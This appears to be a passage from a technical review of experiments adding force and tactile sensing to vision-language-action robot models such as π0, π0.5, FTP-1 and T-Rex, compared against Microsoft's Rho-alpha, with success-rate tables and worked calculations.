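|---|---|---|---|---|
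| Plugging in a charger | 0 | 16 | 10 | 17 |
| Plugging in a USB connector | 0 | 15 | 12 | 17 |
| Pushing a button | 5 | 15 | 11 | 18 |
| Turning a door handle | 2 | 13 | 12 | 15 |
| Unplugging from a socket | 16 | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Stacking cubes | 17 | 18 | 17 | 17 |
| Opening a drawer | 19 | 19 | 18 | 18 |

The gains on the two plugging tasks are far too large to be due to chance, while tasks like stacking cubes, where contact matters less, barely improved. A second model, RDT, also improved, going from 1 successful charger insertion in 20 attempts to 15 in 20 when the researchers added torque as both an input and a prediction.

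But the score of zero without torque overstates how much a good model needs it. Rho later inserted plugs in 26 of 30 trials without touch or force sensing, though with a different robot and plug. A stronger model, a better camera view or an arm that gives way more easily might also have made up for much of the missing torque data in the π0 tests.

The most surprising result is that the "torque prediction only" version plugged in the charger in half its trials, even though it had no torque readings during them. Training it to predict torques apparently helped it handle contact using only images and joint positions.

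The researchers also tested where to feed torque into the model. Given only the current reading, π0 plugged in the charger in 8 of 20 trials when torque entered alongside the images and text, 11 when it filled unused places in the robot-state list, and 12 when it had its own token in the action expert. Differences this small could be due to chance, but the options ranked in the same order in a button-pushing test. The results mildly support feeding touch straight into the action expert, which is the route Andrey Kolobov described for Rho-alpha. They also suggest that putting six wrist readings per arm in the spare places in Rho's state list would be a reasonable first attempt.

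How the model received past readings made a bigger difference. It succeeded 16 times when a single token summarised the recent history, but only 7 times when each past reading had its own token. A gap that large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. Zhang and colleagues think the extra tokens disturb the input pattern that the action expert learned in pretraining.

### Backing out of a jam

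A system described in *FR-VLA* (2026) ran on a UR5e and the smaller UR3e and used their built-in force sensors, so its hardware is close to Microsoft's. Its designers, at two research institutions in Singapore, wanted the model to learn when force matters. From the images and the instruction, it estimates whether the robot is moving freely or in contact, and it uses that estimate to raise or lower the attention its action expert pays to force:

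new score = old score + b + g

The score determines how much weight a force token gets compared with the other inputs. b is a learned baseline, and g depends on the estimated phase. Raising g by 1 multiplies the weight of force relative to the other inputs by about 2.7.

In one recorded trial, a network plug jammed twice. Each time, the force rose sharply and the robot pulled back and tried again, until the plug went in. During the retreats the measured force fell almost to zero, but g stayed high because the robot was still in the middle of an insertion. A simpler rule that used force readings only when the force was large would have stopped using them during the retreats. On a gear assembly task, the simpler rule succeeded in 14 of 20 trials and the full method in 18, though a gap of that size could be due to chance.

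The system averaged a 58.3% success rate over six test stages, 20.8 percentage points above the best of four alternatives. Three of those four also received force or torque data, so the improvement probably comes mostly from using the data better. The system still struggled with a power connector on the side of a network switch, partly hidden from the cameras, succeeding in 7 of 20 attempts.

The model was also fairly slow to react. Its training data had ten time steps a second and it predicted eight steps at a time, so carrying out all eight at the same rate would take 0.8 seconds. That is fast enough to back out of a jam but too slow to regulate force during a push.

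### Commanding a force

ForceVLA2, which Li and colleagues built on π0, outputs a target force along with each movement and passes both to a hybrid position-force controller. The model reads a wrist sensor that takes 300 measurements a second. Force readings reach the action expert by two paths, one that combines them with the images and text and another that carries the raw signal directly. The model also receives a text prompt naming the current step of the task and estimates when to move on to the next.

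The researchers recorded 1,000 demonstrations of five tasks on a single arm. Their operators used a controller that, unlike an ordinary 3D mouse, let them feel the forces. That probably matters for a model that copies forces, because an operator who can't feel them may press much harder than the task requires.

| Success rate, 20 trials per task | π0 | π0 with plain force input | ForceVLA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
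| Pressing a bottle | 35% | 30% | 80% |
| Wiping a vase | 20% | 25% | 75% |
| Wiping a board | 35% | 20% | 70% |
| Retrieving a plate | 0% | 10% | 35% |
| Assembling gears | 0% | 0% | 70% |
| Average | 18% | 17% | 66% |

The model in the middle column received a force measurement but performed no better with it. Li and colleagues suggest that simply adding force to the other inputs can disturb a pretrained model, and they cite *TA-VLA*. But the simplest method in that paper, filling unused places in the state list, raised charger plugging from 0 to 11 successes in 20 attempts. Plain force input therefore sometimes works, but these two results give little basis for predicting whether it would work in Rho-alpha.

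Force control accounts for only part of the gain from 18% to 66%. Adding just the prompt that names the current step raised the average to 27%. Removing the force signal from the module that combines the model's inputs lowered the average from 66% to 50%, but the model without that signal did slightly better at pressing the bottle and wiping the board. Those tasks need only one switch between position and force control, so a force target learned from demonstrations may be enough for them.

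In one demonstration, the researchers suddenly lowered the base under the bottle as the arm was about to press it. ForceVLA2 followed the bottle down and completed the task, while the other VLAs were slow to catch up. A force target makes this possible because, under the admittance formula, the hand keeps moving when there is no contact. The measured force is then zero, so a 3 N target and a damping of 100 N·s/m drive the hand forward at 30 mm a second until it meets something. The same behaviour is a hazard if the robot drops the plug, so a force target also needs limits on speed and distance.

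A robot can also use force measurements to correct a movement already under way. *FAWAM* (2026) describes a model that predicts upcoming forces along with its actions, and a second component that adjusts the motion when contact changes unexpectedly. The system succeeded in 85.0% of real-world trials on average, compared with 63.75% for the best rival that used force and 48.75% for the best vision-only system. As with ForceVLA2, the vision-only systems differ in more than the sensor. But the gap between the two force-aware systems is further evidence that how a robot uses force measurements matters about as much as having them.

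### The case against an extra sensor

Zhang and colleagues object to dedicated force sensors because they add cost and limit a robot's use in some settings, such as harsh environments. The cost argument is weak for the UR5e, which comes with a force sensor. It is stronger for cheaper arms, and a two-armed robot would need two sensors.

Wrist sensors also measure forces that don't come from contact. A 1 kg gripper weighs 9.8 N, and tilting it 10 degrees from the vertical adds about 1.7 N (9.8 × sin 10°) to the sideways reading. Accelerating it at 2 m/s² adds another 2 N. Software can subtract both forces using the gripper's mass and the arm's motion, but it also needs the weight of whatever the robot has picked up. A stiff cable on a plug also pulls on the wrist, with a force that changes as the cable bends.

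A sensor's zero point can also drift. If it is off by 1 N, a controller aiming for 3 N will press with 2 N or 4 N. To avoid relying on a fixed zero when labelling its training data, *FR-VLA* compared each reading with the median of the last ten contact-free readings, and counted a contact only when the difference reached 5 N for three readings in a row. This rule filters out most false alarms, but it would also miss the 4 N touch of a prong on a rim.

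Estimating force from motor currents avoids the extra hardware, but the errors are larger. Zhang and colleagues list poor calibration, electrical noise, and drift as the motors warm up, especially during long or heavy work. Joint friction also causes errors. If the friction estimate is off by 0.5 N·m in a joint 0.4 m from the hand, the force estimate at the hand is off by 0.5 ÷ 0.4 = 1.25 N. An error of that size is tolerable when detecting a jammed charger but too large for handling an egg.

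A more radical option is to use force measurements only during training. *FD-VLA* (2026) presents a model that generates force information from camera images and the robot's state, so the working robot needs no force sensor. The model can't recover a force that changes neither the images nor the robot's state, such as a harder push on a rigid plug by an arm that holds its position exactly. But the charger test, where a model that had only learned to predict torque succeeded half the time, suggests that this approach can provide much of the benefit of force sensing. Microsoft could then use force recordings from UR5e arms to improve a model that also runs on robots without force sensors.

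## Experiments that add touch to an existing robot model

Several research groups have added data from fingertip sensors to models that previously worked from images and text. None tested Rho-alpha or Rho. Their results range from large gains to none, depending on the task and on how the model takes in the touch data.

### Adjusting the camera features

In *Tactile Modality Fusion for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Morissette, Abyaneh and colleagues (2026) added touch to OpenVLA-OFT, an open VLA. They used a single Franka arm with one camera and a DIGIT gel sensor on the gripper.

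A neural network pretrained on tactile images turns the sensor's output into one list of numbers. A smaller network converts that list into a scale γ and a shift β for each feature that the VLA extracts from the camera image:

new feature = old feature × (1 + γ) + β

FiLM (feature-wise linear modulation) uses touch data to multiply an image feature by 1 + γ and then add β. If a feature has the value 2.0 and touch produces γ = 0.1 and β = −0.3, the new value is 2.0 × 1.1 − 0.3 = 1.9. Both γ and β start at zero, so the VLA initially processes images as it did before, and training gradually adds the influence of touch. FiLM adds no tokens to the model's input, but it applies the same scale and shift to the whole image, so it can't use touch to mark a particular spot.

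The researchers compared FiLM with the original model and with two other ways of adding touch. One appends tactile tokens to the image and text tokens, and the other uses cross-attention, extra layers that let each part of the image draw on the tactile features. The researchers trained all versions on 80 demonstrations per task. In the insertion tasks, the robot started with the object already in its gripper.

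| Success rate | No touch | Tactile tokens | Cross-attention | FiLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round peg, 3 mm clearance | 87% | 97% | 63% | 100% |
| Round peg, 2 mm | 67% | 73% | 60% | 87% |
| USB plug | 33% | 43% | 33% | 73% |
| Opening a drawer | 33% | 27% | 20% | 87% |
| Square peg, 3 mm (new shape) | 93% | 93% | 60% | 100% |
| Pentagonal peg, 3 mm (new shape) | 47% | 100% | 53% | 100% |
| Square peg, 2 mm (new shape) | 67% | 87% | 53% | 80% |
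| Pentagonal peg, 2 mm (new shape) | 60% | 73% | 47% | 87% |
| HDMI plug (new connector) | 7% | 13% | 33% | 67% |

Morissette and colleagues report 30 trials per method for the first four tasks and 15 for the others, but their published averages are consistent with the reported results only if the drawer task also had 15. The gains from FiLM on the USB plug and drawer tasks are too large to be due to chance. Cross-attention did worse than using no touch on six of the nine tasks, possibly because its extra layers need more training data.

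Touch also made the robot gentler. On the square peg with 3 mm of clearance, the original model and the FiLM version both nearly always succeeded, but the average peak force fell from 18 N without touch to 5 N with it. With 2 mm of clearance, it fell from 34 N to 7 N.

The ablations provide weaker evidence about touch. Applying FiLM to only a third of the vision encoder's layers still gave success rates of 93% to 100%, but only on pegs with 3 mm of clearance, which are easy for this method. Dimming the camera image by 80% barely affected the model without touch. When half the camera frames froze, that model succeeded in 11 of 15 trials and the FiLM version in all 15, but a gap this large would arise by chance about 10% of the time.

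None of these tests switched off the touch signal in the finished FiLM model, so some of its advantage could come from the extra trainable layers. The lower forces suggest that it used touch, but a robot that lines up the peg better on its first attempt would also push less.

### Drawing touch onto the camera images

Van der Merwe, Shehab and colleagues (2026), in *TAP-VLA*, avoided adding a new input altogether. They drew the tactile readings onto the camera images that π0.5 already receives:

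1. A gel sensor on each finger has printed markers. Software measures how far the markers have shifted since the gripper closed on the object.
2. It averages the shifts over a coarse grid of points on the fingertip.
3. From the position of the hand and the calibration of each camera, it calculates where those points would appear in each image.
4. At each point it draws a coloured line. The direction and length show the shift, and the colour shows its strength.

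Measuring from the moment of the grasp removes most of the effect of the squeeze. The remaining signal comes mainly from the object's weight and anything the object bumps into.

This avoids the work of designing and pretraining a tactile encoder, but π0.5 still needs finetuning to learn what the lines mean. The researchers used 100 demonstrations per task and 20,000 training steps, the same as for the comparison methods.

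A single Franka arm attempted each of four tasks 30 times. In one, it had to put an opaque medicine bottle in an orange container if the bottle was full and a blue one if it was empty. The bottle looked the same either way, but it pulled on the fingers with 4.1 N when full (422 grams) and 0.4 N when empty (38 grams). The robot placed the bottle in the correct container in 24 trials. In another task, it had to balance an object whose centre of mass could be in any of three places, and it succeeded in 25 trials. The other two tasks were fitting a gear onto a peg and a plug into a socket, and it succeeded in 45 of those 60 trials.

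Three other versions of π0.5 each succeeded in fewer than half of their trials overall. One had no tactile input, one received the raw tactile images as extra camera views, and one had a small tactile encoder trained from scratch. On the bottle and balancing tasks, all three did no better than guessing, even though two received readings from the same sensors.

However, an encoder trained from scratch on 100 demonstrations is a fairly weak baseline. In *OpenViTac*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave π0.5 tokens from a pretrained tactile encoder, and in simulation it sorted objects by weight with 89% success, compared with 53% without touch. Drawing lines is therefore a simple way to make touch usable, but a pretrained encoder can also do so.

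The lines also don't show the detailed shape of the contact, and they can hide objects in the scene. Rho could in principle accept such images without changes to its network, but lines only a few pixels long may be hard to detect in its 256-pixel-wide images.

### Inserting pegs with touch, vision and language

*VTLA* (2025) describes a model built on Qwen2-VL 7B, a general vision-language model with no robot training. A UR3 arm, a smaller relative of the UR5e that Microsoft uses, holds a peg above a hole, with one camera on its wrist and a gel sensor on each fingertip. The arm lowers the peg. If the peg hits the rim, the arm lifts it and the model predicts a correction in two horizontal directions and one rotation. The robot gets up to 15 attempts.

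The researchers arranged the sequence of tactile images from each collision in a two-by-two grid, so that a single picture shows how the contact developed. The model receives the tactile pictures first and then the camera image. Language models tend to give more weight to recent input, so this order favours vision. The model then writes its correction as text.

Writing numbers as text creates a problem for training. If the right correction is 1.2 mm, answers of 1.3 and 9.2 each have one wrong digit, and the standard training method does not systematically penalise the larger error more. The researchers therefore added preference learning. They had the trained model produce different answers to the same example, labelled the answer closer to the truth as better, and minimised

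loss = −log σ(β × [log(p_b ÷ r_b) − log(p_w ÷ r_w)])

Here p_b and p_w are the probabilities that the model now gives the better and worse answers, r_b and r_w are the corresponding probabilities before this stage, β sets the strength of the preference, and σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. At the start of this stage, the expression in brackets is zero and the loss is 0.69. If β is 1 and training doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse one, the expression rises to 1.39 and the loss falls to 0.22.

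On examples with unseen shapes, this raised the share of corrections with all three directions right from 27.0% to 31.4%. It made no difference on familiar shapes, and increasing the number of preference pairs from 1,000 to 2,400 didn't help further. The comparison used recorded data, so it doesn't show how many more pegs the robot would insert.

The researchers trained the model entirely in simulation and ran 50 simulated trials per condition, also testing versions with only vision or only touch.

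| Peg and clearance | Vision only | Touch only | Vision and touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square, 2.0 mm | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Square, 1.6 mm | 98% | 90% | 98% |
| Square, 1.0 mm | 90% | 80% | 96% |
| Square, 0.6 mm | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Triangular, 0.6 mm | 82% | 74% | 88% |
| Hexagonal, 0.6 mm | 84% | 80% | 90% |
| Pentagonal, 0.6 mm (unseen) | 82% | 80% | 92% |
| Round, 0.6 mm (unseen) | 94% | 92% | 92% |

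Touch made no difference to success with the loosest fits but appeared to help as the clearance shrank. At a clearance of 0.6 mm, adding touch to vision raised successes across the five shapes from 211 to 226 out of 250. A gap that large would arise by chance about 5% of the time. Touch didn't help with the round peg, perhaps because its rotation doesn't matter.

The advantage of adding touch to vision almost disappeared on the real arm. The robot inserted triangular pegs in 18 of 20 trials and pentagonal pegs in all 20 with vision alone, compared with 19 and 20 when it also used touch, which slightly reduced the number of attempts per insertion. With touch alone, success rates fell from 74% and 80% in simulation to 30% and 40% on the real arm. This drop is a reason for caution about Microsoft's approach, although Rho-alpha, unlike this model, also trained on recordings of physical robots.

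### Where touch should enter the model

Xiang and colleagues divide touch-equipped VLAs into those that treat touch as another basic input, like images and text, and those that keep it in a separate module. A separate module protects what the VLA has already learned, but it may prevent the large part of the model from relating touch to camera images.

Wu, Li and colleagues compared several designs on 11 simulated tasks, using π0.5 as the starting point.

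| Where touch enters | Tactile encoder | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| No touch | None | 48.6% |
| Alongside images and text | AnyTouch2 | 68.7% |
| Alongside images and text | Sparsh | 64.7% |
| FiLM on image features | Sparsh | 56.5% |
| Directly into the action expert | AnyTouch2 | 48.6% |
| A separate tactile expert | T3 | 61.2% |
| Late refinement of the movement | AnyTouch2 | 50.4% |

Here, adding tokens worked better than FiLM even with the same encoder, but Morissette and colleagues found the opposite. The two groups used different VLAs, robots and tasks, so neither method is clearly better in general.

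The result for the action expert matters most for Rho-alpha, because Andrey Kolobov said the model's touch signal goes there. With touch added this way, the robot did no better on average than without it. It improved from 55% to 71% at judging properties such as weight and hardness, but fell from 93% to 62% at assembling gears and opening drawers.

Feeding touch into π0.5's action expert can still work. In *TacInno* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026), a version that did this with an extra training objective averaged 87.5% on six simulated tasks, compared with 47.5% for π0.5 without touch.

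A compact signal may also help. *AT-VLA* (2026) compared three tactile inputs. Six force values worked better than a map of marker shifts, which worked better than a full tactile image. The paper suggests this is because an image adds many tokens and disturbs the pretrained model more. If Rho-alpha receives a few force values per fingertip, as Kolobov's description suggests, it may avoid some of that disturbance.

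### Why a model may ignore touch

A vision-language-action (VLA) model learns by reproducing recorded movements, so it learns to use an input only if that input improves its predictions. For most of a demonstration, the images and the robot's position are enough to predict the next movement. Suppose the prediction error without touch is the same at every training step, and touch would halve it in the 2% of steps where contact details matter. The average error would then fall by only 1%. Training would therefore push the model only weakly towards using touch, even if those steps determine whether the robot can insert a plug.

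The operators may make this worse. A person who steers a robot by sight, without feeling the contact, responds mainly to what is visible, so the recorded movements contain few reactions that only touch could explain.

Much of the touch signal is also redundant. When a gripper closes on a can, the touch sensor's gel dents, but a network can predict the dent from the images and the closing movement. Li, Lou and colleagues measured how well a network could predict a summary of upcoming tactile changes from images, robot position and movements. These inputs alone gave the network 97% of the information about those changes that it could extract when it also had past tactile readings.

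*Feeling the Unexpected* (2026) attributes the problem partly to timing. Images arrive continuously, while useful touch readings come in short bursts, so images dominate training.

The extra objective in *TacInno* addresses this by focusing on what the other inputs can't explain:

tactile innovation = actual tactile change − change predicted from images and movements

During training, the model also predicts a compressed code for this remainder, which includes events such as the start of a slip. The researchers remove the code and the parts that predict it before using the robot. A version with touch but without this training objective averaged 47.5% on four physical tasks, slightly below the 51.5% for a version without touch. Adding the objective raised the average for the version with touch to 70.5%.

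### Testing whether a model uses touch

Li, Lou and colleagues replaced the touch signal in several trained models with a reading that showed no contact. On a simulated task of lifting a can, their own model's success rate fell from 88% to zero. Three other touch-equipped models, including two with tactile pretraining on outside data, lost only 5% to 15% of their success rates. One of the three improved on a similar task with a bottle.

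Touch therefore contributed little to these three models' success at lifting the can. The physical trials also included a version trained without touch. Each figure below comes from 50 trials on a single Franka arm.

| Version of the model | Plug into power strip | Lift can upright | Wipe board | Unscrew cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With touch | 38% | 74% | 88% | 82% |
| Same model, touch blanked | 10% | 46% | 52% | 52% |
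| Trained without touch | 14% | 52% | 62% | 78% |

Performance on the cap task fell by 30 percentage points when the touch input was blanked, but a model trained without touch did almost as well as the model with it. For the plug task, both comparisons suggest that touch helps.

*FELT* (2026) reports a similar effect. A policy trained with touch inserted a tube in 55% of trials, but only 20% when researchers set the tactile readings to zero. A policy trained on vision alone succeeded in 40%. The gain over vision alone was therefore 15 percentage points, but zeroing the readings would have suggested a gain of 35.

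Fan and Guo (2026), in *PredTac*, compared zeros with more realistic substitutes for tactile input. They kept a policy fixed and altered its tactile input in several ways, running 300 simulated trials of each. Software estimated this input from camera images and the robot's position, but the same tests would work with a real sensor.

| Tactile input | USB insertion | Turning a valve |
|---|---|---|
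| Unchanged | 27.7% | 44.0% |
| All zeros | 12.7% | 37.0% |
| Taken from a different trial | 23.7% | 40.3% |
| Taken from slightly earlier in the same trial | 25.7% | 43.7% |
| Same values, rearranged across the fingertip | 24.0% | 33.3% |

On the valve task, rearranging the touch values reduced performance the most, so the policy was using the location of the contact as well as its strength. On the USB task, replacing the touch readings with zeros reduced performance far more than replacing them with readings from a different trial. Much of the drop with zeros probably occurred because the input was unfamiliar to the policy.

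Another control is to train a new model with random numbers in place of the real readings. This keeps the network the same size, so it separates the value of the signal from that of the extra layers. Parés-Morlans, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) did this with a wrist force sensor in *Demystifying When and Why VLAs Fail in Contact-Rich Tasks*, running 40 trials per task. Real readings raised success from 5% to 60% at inserting a key into a hidden lock, and from 17.5% to 75% at pushing a button until it locked. Success at inserting a power plug rose from 40% to 57.5%, which could be due to chance.

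The same test casts some doubt on the torque method that had worked well for plugging in a charger. When Parés-Morlans and colleagues rebuilt the method on π0.5 with their wrist sensor, it did not do significantly better with real readings than with noise on any of the three tasks.

They also improved plug insertion without any force input. Models like π0.5 learn to turn noise into movement, but standard training includes few examples that are almost free of noise, where the smallest corrections matter. Using more of those examples raised plug insertion from 12 to 20 successes in 40 trials. The evidence for that gain is borderline, but it suggests that some failures that seem to come from a missing sense of touch are failures of fine motor control.

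### Tasks where touch added little

Wu, Li and colleagues also tested their best design on a physical robot, and the results depended heavily on the task. Adding touch raised success from 10 to 19 of 20 trials at sorting objects by roughness, from 10 to 17 at picking out an empty can, and from 3 to 4 at inserting a USB plug. Success fell from 5 to 3 on one block-insertion task and stayed at 12 for opening a drawer.

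Extra data helped more than touch did on the USB plug task. Adding 500 simulated demonstrations raised success to 8 of 20 both with and without touch. Touch was more useful when the lighting changed. In gear assembly, the original model without touch fell from 7 successes to 2, while the version with touch stayed at 10.

Touch can also help less when a model has better vision. *GPT-6 Astra Is a Native Visuo-Tactile Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) reports that touch improved OpenAI's model by 17.5 percentage points on one benchmark but by 1.2 points on *OpenViTac*, which provides more camera views. In some tasks meant to require touch, the model picked out faint textures or ridges in the camera images instead.

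A policy without touch can perform poorly even when the cameras capture the information it needs. On a physical robot, Fan and Guo found that a policy without touch inserted a USB plug in 1 of 30 trials, while a policy with a real tactile sensor succeeded in 23. A third policy, which used touch estimated from the wrist camera and the robot's position, succeeded in 21. Most of the useful information was therefore available without a tactile sensor, but the policy without touch hadn't learned to extract it.

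### How close the tests are to Microsoft's demonstrations

The plug tests are the most similar to Microsoft's, especially the *TacInno* task with a power strip. But they all used one arm, and Van der Merwe and colleagues used a plug without a cord that was already in the gripper. Microsoft's robot had to pick up its plug first, so its grip was also uncertain, which could make touch more useful.

The balancing task partly resembles the toolbox task, since a tray of loose tools can be heavier at one end, but none of the experiments involved two arms carrying one object. The closest match to BusyBox is the button that locks when pressed hard enough, but researchers designed that task so that vision alone would not be enough.

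Rho-alpha's sensors may also differ from those in these experiments. The three main studies used gel cameras. Fan and Guo's physical robot used arrays that measure force in three directions at 77 points on each finger, which is closer to Kolobov's description of forces at the fingertips.

The training also differed. Most of these groups added touch during finetuning on a few dozen to a hundred demonstrations per task, whereas Rho-alpha learned to use it through co-training on a much broader mixture. Earlier exposure could make the model better at using touch. But if most of the recordings in that mixture had no tactile readings, co-training could also have trained Rho-alpha to work without them.

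## Experiments that train on touch at scale or react to it quickly

Recordings from different sensors are hard to pool, and a model that plans its movements in chunks responds late to contact. Both problems limit the experiments described so far, and three studies from 2026 address one or both of them.

### One policy for 21 sensors

In *FTP-1*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a single policy on about 3,000 hours of recordings from 26 sources. Bagaria and colleagues cite this dataset as one reason adding touch to Rho now looks more feasible.

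The recordings cover 21 sensors. Seven produce images, five produce grids of readings, and nine produce short lists of numbers. The short lists include wrist force and joint torque readings, so the dataset covers force as well as touch.

The policy builds on π0.5 and brings the different signals together in four steps:

1. Each hand has 24 slots, most of which stand for a place such as a fingertip, part of the palm or the wrist. Software assigns every reading to the slot for its location. A two-finger gripper uses the slots for the thumb tip and the index fingertip.
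2. A small network turns the readings in each slot into one token. Every sensor has its own network, but all image sensors also share nine further layers.
3. The policy adds a learned label to the token to mark its slot. The label for a thumb tip is the same for every sensor.
4. A tactile expert with 300 million parameters processes the tokens, and the action expert reads the result alongside the images and the instruction.

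A dent in a gel and a jump in a force reading therefore reach the tactile expert in the same format. The tactile expert and the vision-language model do not process each other's tokens, which helps preserve what the vision-language model has already learned.

The mixture is less useful for grippers than its size suggests. Yuan and colleagues sampled small sources far more often than large ones, so grippers supplied half of the training examples. Dividing each source's share of the training by its sampling factor implies that people wearing sensor gloves supplied roughly 60% of the raw recordings, while grippers, some of them hand-held, supplied about a fifth (roughly 600 hours).

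### Moving to a new sensor

Yuan and colleagues sent the pretrained policy to five institutions, each of which finetuned it on different hardware. Two of the setups, a Flexiv arm with Xense gel cameras and a Franka arm with Contactile arrays, had sensors absent from the pretraining data. For these, the institutions trained a new sensor network from scratch and finetuned the rest of the policy from its pretrained state.

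The insertion tasks had 100 demonstrations each and the wiping task had 50. Each robot attempted each task 20 times.

| Successes out of 20 | Toy ring onto a peg | USB plug | Wiping a board |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, no touch | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Tactile-VLA | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| FTP-1's network without its pretraining | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| FTP-1 | 11 | 6 | 11 |

FTP-1 succeeded in 28 of 60 trials, and no alternative succeeded in more than nine. That gap is far too large to be chance, though the difference between six and two successes on the USB plug could easily be chance.

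Both new sensors resemble ones in the pretraining data, since Xense is another gel camera and Contactile is another array. The policy also needed demonstrations recorded with the new sensor, so a lab can't simply swap one sensor for another, but the pretrained tactile network is a better starting point than an untrained one.

FTP-1 averaged 62.5% on two setups with familiar sensors, compared with about 46% for π0.5. The same network without FTP-1's pretraining averaged 42%, so adding touch didn't help there until the network had learned from a lot of tactile data. Both setups used five-fingered hands from Sharpa, which employs some of the researchers and supplied data and computing.

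### Separating touch from extra practice

FTP-1's pretraining contained more robot movement data as well as more touch data, and either could explain the gains. Yuan and colleagues tested this with 100 trials on each of six tasks in UniVTAC, a simulated benchmark. The right-hand column below leaves out two lifting tasks that π0.5 can largely solve without touch.

| Model | Six tasks | Four tasks |
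|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 49.2% | 31.5% |
| π0.5 with further training on the same robot movements | 57.0% | 44.0% |
| Pretrained without touch, tactile parts added for finetuning | 50.0% | 36.5% |
| FTP-1 with half the data and half the training steps | 59.0% | 46.0% |
| FTP-1 | 66.7% | 59.5% |

The extra robot movements alone raised π0.5's score by 7.8 percentage points, a little under half of FTP-1's lead over the original π0.5. The remaining 9.7 points are a fairer estimate of what tactile pretraining added.

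Tactile pretraining mattered more with the unfamiliar Xense sensor. FTP-1 succeeded in 17 of 40 insertion trials with that sensor. The version pretrained without touch scored 37.5 percentage points lower, which implies about two successes in 40.

The researchers also froze the tactile network and tested how well other software could detect slips and estimate force from its output. Pretraining raised the slip-detection score, which balances missed slips against false alarms, from 0.725 to 0.780. It did not improve force estimates, whose average error stayed at about 0.11 N on one test and rose from 0.27 to 0.31 N on another. FTP-1 does not control force, so its training depended little on preserving exact force values.

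In an outside test on the same benchmark, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026, *TF²-Steering*) measured a more modest 57.7% for FTP-1, only two points above their result for π0.5. They trained each model on several tasks at once and ran 50 trials per task, so the conditions differed. On their physical robot, FTP-1 had a clearer lead, with an average progress score of 52.7% against 40.2%.

### The delay inside an action chunk

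More tactile data does not shorten the wait between one plan and the next. With Rho's pretraining setting of 25 actions between observations, a robot that runs at 30 actions a second waits

25 ÷ 30 ≈ 0.83 seconds.

Suppose a plug starts to slide through the fingers at 50 mm a second, just after the model has taken its readings. If the fingertips are 20 mm long, the plug leaves the grip after 20 ÷ 50 = 0.4 seconds. A touch sensor would record the whole slip, but the model would receive the data only after the plug had fallen. If slips start at random moments, the average wait for the next readings is about 0.42 seconds, still slightly longer than the slip itself. The model then needs additional time to compute a response.

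| Actions between touch readings | Longest wait at 30 actions a second | Distance the plug slides |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.83 s | 42 mm |
| 10 | 0.33 s | 17 mm |
| 4 | 0.13 s | 7 mm |
| 1 | 0.03 s | 2 mm |

The simplest remedy is to replan sooner, which Rho's settings already allow, but computing time limits how soon. Chen and colleagues' system takes 240 milliseconds to generate a chunk on one consumer graphics card, about as long as seven actions take at this rate. It therefore could not build a whole new plan every four actions. Successive plans may also conflict, for instance on which side of a cup to pass, and frequent replanning makes this more likely.

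Rho has an option, called real-time chunking, to compute the next chunk of actions while the arm is still moving, which avoids pauses and jerks. But each new chunk relies on a touch reading taken before the computation began.

Another remedy is a fast correction loop outside the model. A controller that checks the fingertips 100 times a second could tighten the grip after the plug had slipped about half a millimetre. This handles slips, but the controller can't determine which way to move a jammed plug. The other two studies explore a compromise in which a learned part of the model reacts to touch without rerunning the rest.

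### Running the tactile part more often

In *T-Rex*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a two-armed Dexmate robot with Sharpa hands. Each of the ten fingertips measures three forces and three torques, and maps how deeply its surface is dented.

They first recorded 100 hours of demonstrations on this robot. For variety, they paired 207 household objects with 22 basic movements, such as pressing, sliding and twisting, and discarded impossible pairs such as pouring a solid block. They made 7,755 recordings of the remaining 502 pairs in ten weeks.

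The model describes the touch at each fingertip in three ways:

- It compresses the last 16 force readings, about half a second, into one of 64 codes. A code stands for a typical pattern over time, and rounding to the nearest pattern removes some of the sensor's drift.
- It keeps the current force reading as exact numbers.
- It passes the dent map through a small image network.

Like Rho, T-Rex turns noise into movement in ten steps, but it divides them between two networks. An action expert takes the first six steps using the camera images and the instruction. A smaller tactile expert takes the last four using touch and the saved results of the earlier steps. The robot carries out 16 actions per chunk, and after every four actions the tactile expert repeats its four steps with new readings. At 30 actions a second, the model gets new touch readings about every 0.13 seconds and new images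 about every 0.53 seconds.

In the earlier example, a number falls from 1.2 to 0.2 in steps of 0.1, reaching 0.6 after six steps. If the fingertip readings then show that it should end at 0.1, the tactile expert can make each of the four remaining steps 0.125 instead of 0.1. To prepare the model for images that are slightly out of date, the researchers trained it with touch readings from up to 12 time steps after the images.

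Niu and colleagues tested 12 tasks, including opening a padlock, moving an egg and screwing in a light bulb, with 16 trials each. The scores include credit for partly finished tasks. T-Rex averaged 65%, and the best alternative, which started from NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, averaged 35%.

They then removed parts of the system and repeated six of the tasks.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full model | 65% |
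| Without the force-history codes | 58% |
| Force only, no dent maps | 59% |
| Dent maps only, no force | 54% |
| Without the faster tactile updates | 60% |
| Without touch | 42% |

Touch raised the score by 23 percentage points, far more than the five added by faster updates. The effect of faster updates is probably real, because the score fell on all six tasks without them. However, the slower version probably still received touch about every half second, which is more often than a model that executes 25 actions at a time does.

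The 100 hours of demonstrations raised the average on these tasks from 45% to 65%. They taught the model both to control the robot and to use touch, and we can't tell from the experiment how much each contributed to the gain. The model had also learned from almost 23,000 hours of video of people using their hands. Without that video, the average was 34%.

In one padlock trial, the key slipped out of the robot's hand, and in a toothpaste trial, the robot squeezed far too hard. Reacting quickly to touch should prevent failures like these.

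### Changing a chunk while it forms

In Chen and colleagues' system, touch influences every step from noise to movement. The action expert predicts a velocity, as Rho's does, and a tactile expert adds a correction:

corrected velocity = base velocity + Δv

In the example above, the base velocity is 1.0. A correction of 0.1 makes each of the ten steps 0.11 long, so the number ends at 0.1.

The correction depends on both predicted and measured touch. Before a chunk begins, a separate network with about 500 million parameters predicts the coming tactile images from the current ones and the camera view. This forecast stays fixed while the robot carries out the chunk, but the measured touch is updated as new readings arrive. If the forecast includes firm contact and the sensor detects none, for instance, the hand may have missed the object.

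After each block of actions, the system discards the completed ones and regenerates the rest of the chunk using the latest touch reading. Users can choose the block length. The base action expert never receives touch data, so it also works alone.

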